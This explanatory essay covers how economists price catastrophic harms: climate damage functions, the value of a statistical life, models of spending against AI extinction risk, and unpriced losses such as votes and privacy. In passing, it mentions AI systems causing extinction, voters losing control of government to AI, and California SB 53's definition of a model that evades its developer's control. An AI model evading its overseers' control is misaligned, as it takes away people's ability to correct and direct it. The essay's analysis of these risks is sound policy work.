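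In the January 2026 version of their paper, warming that reaches 3°C above preindustrial levels by 2100 leaves GDP per person 53% below what it would have been otherwise, with a 95% interval of 29% to 77%. The social cost of carbon is more than $1,200 a ton, with an interval of $399 to $2,015. Estimating damages from local temperatures lowers it to $149 a ton.

The disagreement extends to warming that has already happened. Bilal and Känzig estimate that GDP per person would be more than 20% higher today if the world had not warmed since 1960. In DICE-2023, the first degree of warming causes a loss of about 0.3%. Economists have detailed records of this period, but they can't observe how economies would have grown without warming. Growth also varies enough for other reasons that a gradual loss could go unnoticed.

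The higher figure warrants caution. The 173-country dataset contains only 60 values of its most important variable, global average temperature, because there is just one per year. The method also assumes that the effect of large, permanent warming can be estimated from small, temporary fluctuations. Bilal and Känzig report similar results when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions, but Curtin and Burgess found that the results from the 1960–2019 data, which determine the main carbon price, are sensitive to El Niño. They found the longer dataset more robust but note that it omits many of the most climate-vulnerable countries. Owen and Schneider (2026), in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, accept that local studies may miss shocks that spread through trade and supply chains. Their main reservation is that a single global relationship hides which regions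 and industries would suffer.

### The official US price

US agencies began using a social cost of carbon after a 2008 court ruling on fuel efficiency. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces how the official values changed. The table's 2010, 2021 and 2023 values are for a ton emitted in 2030.

| Year | Value per ton | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
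| 2010 | $50 (2007 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2019 | $1 to $8 (2016 dollars) | 7% to 3% | United States only |
| 2021 | $89 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | $140 to $380 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide |

The very low 2019 values mostly reflect decisions about whose losses to count and how heavily to discount future ones. A dollar of damage a century from now is worth about 14 cents today at a discount rate of 2%, but about a tenth of a cent at 7%. Lower discount rates also explain much of the rise in academic estimates. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* starts with a DICE value of $44. Newer climate and economic projections and a 3% discount rate raise it to $59, and new damage functions for four sectors raise it to $80. Lowering the discount rate to 2% raises it to $185.

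In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the official estimates. In May, Clark (2025) told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that they would need to monetize emissions in few cases, if any. Even where courts required agencies to quantify emissions, he instructed them not to state the damage in dollars, because the uncertainties were "too great" and the figures would mislead the public. He listed some uncertainties that economists take seriously, such as the discount rate and future growth, but also whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate scientists regard as settled.

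Curtin and Burgess also think that historical data cannot give a reliable figure, but they conclude that climate change may still do great economic harm and that governments should use methods designed for deep uncertainty. Zero is not the best estimate of a cost just because the cost is uncertain. If an agency counts the expense of a regulation in dollars but leaves out the climate damage it would prevent, that damage does not affect the decision unless officials consider it separately.

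### What an AI damage function would need

Analysts building a similar function for AI would first have to choose its input. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that global temperature is a sufficient statistic for damage, meaning that they need nothing else about the climate to predict the loss. They acknowledge that this ignores the speed of warming and captures its cumulative effects only indirectly. None of the obvious candidates for AI, such as computing power, benchmark scores or the number of agents in use, comes close to sufficient. The same system could do very different amounts of harm depending on who has access to it, what safeguards it has and how well potential victims have prepared.

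SaferAI's cyber study already contains a limited damage function, which converts scores on two hacking benchmarks into annual losses in dollars. Its input cannot exceed a perfect score on both benchmarks, however much more capable later systems become. The link between scores and losses comes from expert judgment and a language model's estimates, whereas Bilal and Känzig estimated theirs from 160 years of data.

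A damage function for AI as a whole could combine separate estimates for different kinds of harm, as some climate models do for different sectors. It would be hard to test against experience. El Niño helps economists separate the effect of temperature from other influences because it warms and cools the world for reasons unrelated to the economy. AI capabilities have mostly increased, and businesses, criminals and regulators have been adapting at the same time, which makes the effect of AI harder to separate. A long outage at a major provider, or new restrictions in one country, might offer a similar test, but only for the harms that current systems can cause.

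Human extinction either happens or does not, so the function would instead have to show how its probability changes with the input. That probability would then have to be multiplied by a value for the lives lost.

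## Valuing deaths, from one statistical life to human extinction

Governments already put a dollar value on preventing deaths, based on what people will pay to make their own lives slightly safer. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the hazard would prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the payment divided by the reduction in risk:

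VSL = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, not the price they put on their own certain death. But an AI catastrophe could change that risk by a very large amount.

### Where the official figures come from

Economists often estimate the VSL from wages. If one job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death and pays $1,000 more than an otherwise similar job, the implied value is $10 million. This assumes that workers know the risks and can choose between the jobs. Surveys avoid that assumption by asking people what they would pay for more safety, but the answers are hypothetical. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European agencies on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

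The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The department has raised the value from $9.1 million for 2012 to reflect higher prices and real incomes. The estimates are fairly uncertain. In 2021, the department's main figure was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

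The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) partly abandoned this practice in January 2026, when it stopped monetizing the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying that the estimates were too uncertain and that single figures misled the public. According to ABC News (2026), EPA administrator Lee Zeldin replied to critics that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for valuing risks to life, called a value of zero for expected lives saved "unprecedented" in an email quoted by Newsday.

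Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, point out that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. They add that it still states companies' compliance costs in dollars, and that its January analysis has only six lines on the uncertainty in those costs. If uncertainty rules out a dollar figure for deaths prevented, it would seem to rule out one for costs too.

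### An ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley use the VSL to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they estimate a chance of about 1.85% that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will cause one over the next decade. They propose a package of safety measures that would cost less than $400 billion and, in their judgment, reduce that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points.

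Since a global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, the package would lower each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 deaths on average. At $7 million per death prevented, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

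This calculation applies the VSL to a risk change close to those that VSL studies examine. Each person's risk falls by about 1 in 1,800 over the decade, or 1 in 18,000 a year, and the studies often look at changes of around 1 in 10,000. The assumption that the package reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is much weaker. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours. They judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. If the package reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 points, it would cost more than it was worth on the other assumptions.

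The AI part of the package needs a smaller reduction in risk to justify its cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. At the same VSL and discount rate, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

### How much should society spend?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, looks for the best amount to spend instead of testing one package. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a society that divides its income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk of extinction. The risk δ(x) falls as spending rises, and extinction either happens at the end of the period or never. Society chooses x to maximize

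u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption now, V is the utility of the rest of people's lives if they survive, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good either way:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is what another dollar of consumption is worth. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar could buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this rearranges to

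s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%, and divides a VSL of $10 million by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person to get a value of life of about 180. The product is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones reads this as a lower bound on the share of GDP worth spending. That holds only if the elasticity is at least 0.01, and nobody has data on how spending affects the risk of extinction.

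In a fuller calculation, Jones assumes that the danger lasts ten years, that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also runs 10 million simulations in which the extinction risk varies between 0% and 2% and the other main assumptions vary too. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across these simulations. In 33.1% of them it is zero, because the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it.

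However, the annual percentages are too high, because the model treats ten years' income as one unit when it counts spending but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. Jones estimates that people would pay about 1.2 years' consumption to remove the whole 1% risk. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years' consumption and lowers the risk only to 0.67%, a reduction worth about 0.4 years' consumption.

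Putting both in ten-year units divides the value of life by ten. At Jones's baseline, the first dollar spent on safety then buys only about 42 cents' worth of risk reduction, so the best amount to spend is zero. The 1.8% becomes a total for the decade, or about 0.18% of GDP a year. The simulated average would also fall, and the best amount to spend would be zero in more of the simulations.

The corrected model still supports heavy spending if the risk is higher. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk of extinction exceeds about 2.4%. The optimal amount is 8.3% of GDP a year for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger estimates the risk over the next decade at roughly 10%.

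Cheaper safety measures would also change the answer. If a fifth of a year's GDP could remove half of the removable risk, it would be worth spending about 2% of GDP a year even at a 1% risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about what safety spending can achieve. Under his baseline, $400 billion of US spending would reduce the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what they assume. Both analyses use similar values for a life, so this difference explains most of their disagreement.

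### Accepting a risk of extinction in return for growth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when a dangerous AI is worth developing. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Under these assumptions, society should continue using it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption.

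How soon that ratio reaches 10 depends on η, the measure of risk aversion from the dismal theorem. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), the value of life rises slowly with income, and society should use the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η = 2, extra consumption quickly loses value, so society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at either value of η.

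Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking for permanently faster growth. Some of his scenarios include medical advances that halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (η) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

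When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because extinction also affects how long people live, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could therefore accept a much larger risk than someone who expects it only to make people richer, even if they agree on the VSL.

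*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a far more cautious conclusion. It considers AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and either causes extinction immediately or produces 30% annual growth forever. Without this AI, the economy grows at 1.75% a year. With η = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the largest acceptable risk of extinction is 0.28%. It is 45% if η = 1 and about 0.001% if η = 2.

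The 0.28% figure depends on a very high value of life. In the model, being alive is no better than being dead when consumption is 1, and the results imply that consumption today is about 47,000. At that level, people are so close to maximum utility that faster growth would barely benefit them. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with the six times that Jones derives from the VSL. If today's consumption is set at 16 instead, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

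### From a small risk to certain death

The VSL helps constrain these models because it ties them to choices people actually make. But those choices involve small risks. For larger risks, it matters whether people are paying to avoid the danger or being paid to accept it, because their wealth limits what they can pay, while the amount they would demand may be unlimited.

Jones's utility function for η = 2 shows how quickly the two amounts diverge. Utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 for an average American today and death has a utility of zero. If someone faces a probability p of immediate death, the most they would pay to remove it, as a share of their consumption for the rest of their life, is

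6p/(1 + 6p)

This has the same form as Weitzman's formula for civilization. To accept the risk voluntarily, they would need their consumption to rise permanently by at least

6p/(1 − 7p)

The VSL alone would suggest 6p in both cases.

| Risk of death | VSL extrapolation | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
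| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | no amount is enough |
| 100% | 600% | 86% | no amount is enough |

For risks of death up to about 1%, the VSL is a good guide to both what people would pay to avoid the risk and what they would demand to accept it. At 10%, it overstates the first amount and greatly understates the second. Above one in seven, no increase in consumption would compensate them for the risk, because utility can never exceed 7.

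An analyst therefore has to decide whether a company needs the public's permission to expose people to the risk, a judgment about fairness that cannot be derived from the VSL. If the public must pay to make AI safer, the relevant amount is what people would pay. If the company must compensate the public for exposing it to a 10% chance of death, the amount is more than five times as large.

VSL also depends on income. Under the same utility function, doubling someone's consumption more than quadruples their VSL. The function gives life no value at a seventh of average US consumption, although many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. A model fitted to average Americans can therefore give absurd results for the rest of the world. Multiplying the US value by the world's population avoids this problem, but it assigns poorer people a higher willingness to pay than they have.

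### Everyone dying at once

Extinction also removes conditions that wage studies depend on. When one worker in 10,000 dies, the economy carries on, and the worker's family and community survive. Extinction destroys both the income that would pay for safety and everything the dead would have left behind. Jones acknowledges that his earlier model treats the certain death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance of extinction, since each person has a 10% chance of dying in both. Many people think extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason, which is that a population can recover from scattered deaths by having more children, but not from extinction.

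Cost-benefit analysis often treats a policy as worthwhile if those who gain could compensate those who lose, even if they never do. This test also stops making sense for extinction, because it needs losers who are still alive. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, notes that American common law awards no damages for death itself, only for related harms such as the losses of surviving relatives. If everyone died instantly, the legal damages might be zero. This is a good reason not to measure harm by compensation after the event, since a disaster that left no survivors could result in lower damages than one that left some.

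The VSL is estimated from people's job choices and survey answers, so it also leaves out people who have not been born. Analysts can add a value for them, but its size is an ethical judgment. Jones includes one future generation the size of today's population and assumes that each life in it is worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. This triples the value of avoiding extinction. Shulman and Thornley would instead count what living people are willing to pay on behalf of future generations. If each American gave $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think could fund extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start again.

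### From $600 trillion to $3.87 septillion

Some writers have nevertheless tried to put a total price on extinction. Richard Posner, a US appeals judge, needed one to decide whether a particle accelerator on Long Island was worth the remote chance that it would destroy the Earth. He multiplied $50,000 per life by 6 billion people, then doubled the result as a rough allowance for future lives, which gave $600 trillion.

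Posner knew that wage studies implied a value of about $5 million per life. He chose a much lower value because he thought people demand disproportionately little compensation, and perhaps none, for accepting extremely small risks. Johnson replies that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was, and that Posner's adjustment builds people's irrationality about small risks into the calculation. Using $5 million for each of 6 billion people, Johnson gets $30 quadrillion, 50 times Posner's total, before counting any future lives. For those, he assumes that 6 billion people will be alive at any time for the 5 billion years until the Sun destroys the Earth, and values each year of life at $129,000. The total is $3.87 septillion ($3.87 × 10²⁴).

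Johnson's objection to the $50,000 is sound for valuing small reductions in risk. Limited wealth cannot explain a 100-fold fall in the VSL as risks shrink, because the table above shows payments staying almost exactly proportional to risk when both are small. Even with his correction, though, nobody could pay $30 quadrillion, which is about 250 years of world output at the current level of roughly $120 trillion a year.

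These totals lead to very different decisions. Posner put the chance of disaster at one in 10 million a year, or about one in a million over the accelerator's ten-year life. Before discounting, the expected loss is $600 million using his total, $30 billion using Johnson's total for living people, and $3.87 quintillion if future lives count. In Posner's discounted figures, the accelerator has benefits of $2.1 billion and other costs of $1.7 billion, and the project is a net loss of $100 million. Johnson shows that changing the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and the yearly benefits from $250 million to $350 million, turns this loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. He concludes that cost-benefit analysis is of little help in such a case.

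### Several catastrophes at once

Estimates of what society would pay to avoid individual catastrophes cannot simply be added together, even if each estimate is good. Society might pay 10% of GDP to prevent any one of Pindyck's twelve catastrophes, but it cannot pay 120% of GDP to prevent them all. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck proved that even when preventing each catastrophe would be worth its cost on its own, preventing all of them can be a mistake.

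Suppose society would permanently give up 60% of its consumption to avoid each of two catastrophes on its own. If η = 2, the model adds the ratios of consumption given up to consumption kept. Giving up 60% leaves 40%, so the ratio is 1.5 for each catastrophe and 3 for both. A ratio of 3 means giving up 75%, so avoiding both is worth 75% of consumption, rather than the 120% that adding the two shares would give.

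Now suppose that preventing either catastrophe costs half of whatever consumption society has. Preventing one costs 50% and is worth 60%, so society should do it. Preventing both leaves only a quarter of the original consumption, a cost of 75%. The benefit is also 75%, so society would be no better off than if it had prevented neither. The best choice is to prevent only one, even though each would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

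The interaction is negligible when the amounts are small. If avoiding each catastrophe were worth 1% of consumption, avoiding both would be worth 1.98%. An official can therefore assess a few modest safety programs separately, but not a set of programs that would each take a large part of national income.

The benefits of safety measures can also overlap. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 1% risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen, which requires both an initial outbreak and a failure to contain it. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and better monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak leads to extinction. Either measure alone reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other reduces it by only another 0.25. Martin and Pindyck's result would hold even without this overlap, because it comes from how much poorer society becomes as it pays for each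 measure.

### When the VSL supports a lower bound

The VSL is most useful for valuing a safeguard that slightly reduces everyone's chance of death at a modest cost. Suppose a safeguard would lower each American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million. With 330 million people, it would prevent 330 deaths on average. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the benefit is about $4.7 billion. This figure excludes people in other countries and people not yet born, so the benefit is larger if the safeguard helps them and their lives are given any value. An official could approve the safeguard at a cost of $1 billion without putting a dollar value on extinction.

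This is a lower bound on the value of a given reduction in risk. It is a reason to spend only if there is good evidence that the safeguard would achieve that reduction. The official would also have to subtract any deaths the safeguard caused, for instance by delaying medical advances. If the safeguard raised each person's chance of dying from disease by more than one in a million, it would cause more American deaths than it prevented.

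Multiplying the same $14.2 million by all 330 million Americans gives $4.7 quadrillion, about 170 years of US GDP. No population could pay that amount, and wage studies don't measure how much money people would accept in exchange for everyone's death.

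## Harms without a market price

Governments can price small risks of death because people already trade safety for pay. No such evidence exists for many other losses that AI might cause. An elected council would lose much of its power if officials approved whatever an AI system recommended, and cheap AI surveillance could end most people's privacy. If AI agents ran banks, courts and ministries, people might be unable to take back control of those institutions. A small culture could die out if its young people spent their days with AI systems that barely knew its language. These losses could happen without killing anyone or destroying any property, so a calculation based on market prices would miss most of the harm.

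### What "it has no price" can mean

Someone who says that self-government has no price may mean only that nobody has measured its price. In that case, better data could provide one, as wage studies did for mortality risk.

A different claim is that no sum of money is exactly as valuable as self-government, however much data economists collect, though some sums might be clearly too small.

A person may also think that trading self-government for money is wrong. That objection doesn't depend on missing data, since the buyer in a corrupt election may know exactly what a vote costs.

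Philosophers discuss the last two claims as problems of incommensurability, a word they use in several ways. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Ruth Chang (2013) reserves it for values that share no unit of measurement, and calls two things incomparable if neither ranks above the other and they are not equal or related in any other positive way. Values that share no unit can still be ranked. Most people are sure that a human life matters more than a dessert, though they could not say how many times more. If some values share no unit with money, cost-benefit analysis cannot measure them accurately. Aristotle denied that money could measure everything, but hinted that it might do well enough for practical purposes.

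### When a little more money settles nothing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses an example from Joseph Raz to show how two options can lack a precise ranking. Someone is choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the original two careers are not equally good.

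The same test applies to money. Suppose an official cannot say whether saving $2 billion is better or worse than protecting a region's right to govern itself. If the right were worth exactly $2 billion, saving $2.001 billion would clearly be better. If the extra $1 million makes no difference to the official's judgment, the right is not worth exactly $2 billion. The same could be true of every sum from $500 million to $20 billion. An analyst who needs a single number would have to pick one arbitrarily from that range, but the official could still rank the right above saving $100 million.

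Philosophers disagree about why this happens. Perhaps one option is better and people don't know enough to see it. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague, like "bald", so some comparisons have no definite answer. Chang thinks the two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The explanation matters for planning research, because more study would narrow the range if the cause is ignorance but might not if it is vagueness or parity.

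### When the trade itself is the objection

Raz also imagines someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and most people would be indignant at such an offer. In his view, believing that companionship with a spouse cannot be compared with money is part of what makes someone capable of it. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean people who took the offer were acting against reason.

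Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different goods in different ways. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ordinarily ask what they owe to their mother and to their friend. Adding up the total value of each would serve no purpose. Many citizens probably think of the right to vote in this way, as something their government owes them, and would find it odd to be asked what they would pay for it.

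Chang replies that people who would never sell a friend might gladly give up money to gain one. If friendship and money were incomparable, they should refuse both trades. She thinks such people rank friendship far above money, at least up to some threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives her reply to Anderson that people sometimes have to compare very different kinds of goods, and can do so even if the goods share no valuable feature.

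Governments also forbid people to sell their votes but spend money on polling stations and fraud prevention. An official who thinks selling a right is wrong still has to decide how much to spend on protecting it.

### How economists estimate a price

One approach is the contingent valuation survey, the most common stated-preference method, in which researchers describe a good and ask respondents what they would pay for it. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the state funded such a survey. It estimated that the American public was willing to pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill, as Carson (2012) recounts, while another team estimated the direct economic losses at $4 million. Nearly all of the $3 billion came from people who cared about the coast but didn't use it.

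Economists can also study behavior in related markets. For privacy, they have estimated what Americans would give up to avoid telemarketers at between a few cents and slightly more than $30. This approach measures only the part of privacy that the market deals with.

The third approach is to find out how much compensation people demand for giving something up. Guth and Weck-Hannemann (1997), in *Do People Care about Democracy?*, let participants sell their right to vote in Germany's parliamentary election of October 1994, using a procedure that gave them no reason to misstate their lowest price. In a similar experiment by Tontrup and Morton during another real election, more people refused to sell their voting rights than later voted, so some turned down money for a right they did not use. Participants were also more willing to take money to stay home on election day than to give up the right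 itself. A price based on how people use their votes would leave out whatever made these people refuse to sell.

The price of an individual vote also leaves out the value of living in a democracy. A person who sells one vote still has that benefit, because a single vote almost never decides a national election, but everyone would lose it if everyone lost the vote. Multiplying the price of one vote by the number of voters is therefore a poor measure of what they would lose together.

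A survey price may also include losses that an analyst has already counted. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2020) separates the wish for privacy itself from the fear of losing money when a company learns personal details. The wish for privacy itself was worth between $0 and $5 for each demographic fact. An analyst who has already counted the financial losses from misused data should add only this amount.

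### Two hundred thousand birds for the price of two thousand

A usable price should rise with the size of the loss. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) tested this on 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. The survey described a plan to cover waste-oil ponds so that migrating waterfowl would not land in them. Depending on the version, the plan would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 bird deaths a year. Willingness to pay did not increase with the number of birds. If people pay the same for all three plans, the implied value of a bird in the largest plan is one-hundredth of its value in the smallest.

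In the team's second experiment, 1,607 people answered questions about oil spills. Respondents who chose their own figure offered more to reduce the damage from small spills alone than from all spills, including large ones. The form of the question also affected the answers. Of the respondents asked whether they would pay $1,000, 34% said yes, but only 3% of those who chose their own figure named $1,000 or more.

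Exxon funded this research while facing claims over the Alaska spill, although the team reports that the company did not influence its choice of topics or methods. Economists who defend the surveys reply that in most studies people are willing to pay more for larger goods. That finding does not show that the amount rises by as much as it should. The increase need not be proportional, since people may reasonably care less about each additional bird. But an analyst comparing a local loss of privacy with a national one has to know roughly how much greater the national loss is.

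Hausman (2012) reviewed two decades of research on contingent valuation and called the method "hopeless". According to an OECD manual, he prefers no number to one from contingent valuation surveys, and would have experts set the values. Experts might answer more consistently, but it is unclear why their valuation of other people's privacy or votes should count for more than those people's own.

### Buying privacy and selling it

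The price people put on a right also depends heavily on whether they already have it. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) describes an experiment with 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Outside a control group, each woman ended up with either a $10 gift card that kept her purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked them to her name. Of the women first handed the $10 card, 52.1% kept it rather than swap it for the $12 card. Of those first handed the $12 card, only 9.7% swapped it for the anonymous one.

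Limited wealth cannot explain this difference, because both groups chose between the same two final outcomes. The order of the options also seemed to matter. Among women who started with neither card, 42.2% chose the anonymous card when its description came first and 26.7% when it came second, though this difference was only marginally significant.

The gap can be much larger in surveys. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, asked 2,416 Americans about the privacy of their data. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep it but would demand $80 a month to give it up. If 100 million people held the median values, their privacy would be worth $6 billion a year by the first measure and $96 billion by the second.

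*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) combined studies that measured both what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up. On average, people demanded about 3.3 times as much as they would pay, and about 6.2 times as much for environmental goods. The gap was smaller for ordinary private goods, so it is widest for the kinds of goods that have no market price to check the answers against.

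The usual explanation for why sellers of privacy ask more than buyers offer is that people feel losses more strongly than gains. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, suggested another explanation to Acquisti and colleagues. Sellers may name a high price to show that their dignity is not for sale, while buyers may name a low one because they object to paying for privacy they believe they are already entitled to. If he is right, both prices are partly protests against the trade, and averaging them would not give a true price.

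### Non-economic losses in climate negotiations

Climate negotiators have had to deal with losses of this kind for years. They use the term "loss and damage" for the effects of climate change that countries fail to prevent or adapt to. These include economic losses, such as crops and buildings, and non-economic losses of things that people do not usually trade in markets, such as a homeland, a burial ground or a way of life.

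The Paris Agreement of 2015 lists non-economic losses among the subjects on which countries should cooperate, without assigning them a monetary value. Small island states and other vulnerable countries have long sought compensation, but the accompanying decision rules out using the agreement's article on loss and damage as a basis for liability or compensation. In 2022, governments at a conference in Egypt agreed to create a fund to help developing countries respond to both economic and non-economic losses.

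A separate category for non-economic losses allows an account of the damage to include a flooded burial ground, which has no price, but it does not tell the fund how to divide its money. Suppose the fund has $20 million left and two applications, each for the full amount. One would rebuild a coastal road, and the other would move a village and its graves inland and record its oral history. If the fund chooses the village, the $20 million is the cost of the move, not the value of the old homeland, which the villagers will still have lost. If it chooses the road, the village gets nothing, even though its loss is classified as non-economic.

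### What happens to a harm that nobody prices

Defenders of monetization can reply, as they can for climate damage, that every budget or permit trades some harm against a benefit, and that a harm left out of the dollar figures may count as zero. This could easily happen with AI scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues mention non-commensurable harm among the difficulties of analyzing AI risk, but their underwriters still price every scenario in dollars. If voters peacefully lost control of their government to AI systems, the dollar loss might be close to zero.

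Suppose a government can fund only one of two projects that cost the same. The first automates its paperwork and saves $2 billion. The second replaces a faulty AI system that checks the electoral roll, and so stops a million eligible people from permanently losing the vote. A comparison in dollars alone favors the first project because it counts the second project's benefit as zero.

Break-even analysis works out how much the unpriced benefit would have to be worth to change the decision. If C is the saving that the government would give up, N is the number of people protected and Δp is the reduction in the probability of the loss, the break-even value for each person is

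V = C/(N × Δp)

If the million people would certainly lose the vote without the second project and certainly keep it with the project, V is $2,000. Someone with 40 years of voting ahead and a national election every two years would lose 20 votes, so this comes to $100 an election. An official could decide that the right to vote is worth more than that without saying how much more. The case for the second project is even stronger because the $2,000 leaves out everyone else in the country, who would live under governments chosen without those million votes.

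The answer is less clear when the second project would only make the loss less likely.

| Reduction in the chance of losing the vote | Break-even value per person |
|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | $2,000 |
| 10 points | $20,000 |
| 1 point | $200,000 |
| 0.1 points | $2 million |

In the bottom row, reasonable officials could disagree about which project to choose. They might learn more by investigating how likely the faulty system is to remove voters than by commissioning a survey on the value of a vote, because a tenfold change in that probability changes the break-even value tenfold.

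Break-even analysis can also work with a disputed range of prices. If the value of data privacy lies between the $5 and $80 a month that Winegar and Sunstein found, a privacy rule that costs each person $3 a month is worth having and one that costs $100 is not. For a rule that costs $20, the government would first have to decide whether people are already entitled to their privacy or should have to buy it.

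This method will not satisfy someone who thinks a government must never trade votes for savings. That person would fund the second project in every row of the table. But the principle does not help a government choose between two groups of voters at risk when it can afford to protect only one. The principle may also have limits. Chang notes that moderate versions of duty-based ethics let a duty give way when the stakes are high enough, for example to prevent a nuclear holocaust.

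Not every choice reveals a price. Chang describes an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16, and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. She does this because she wants a life with room for more than one value, not because she values a meal above a patient's life. Similarly, a government that pays for parks while some voters remain at risk has not necessarily put a price on their votes, so past budgets are a poor source of prices for later decisions.

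### Deaths or dollars in California's AI law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, avoids converting deaths into dollars. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025).

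The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Since either outcome is enough, legislators did not have to decide how many dollars equal a death. The law does not imply that the two outcomes are equally bad, and it counts a serious injury the same as a death, so dividing $1 billion by 50 does not give the price of a life. The result, $20 million, is still not far from the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million for a statistical life. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues paired a million deaths with $100 billion at its catastrophic level, which works out to only $100,000 per death.

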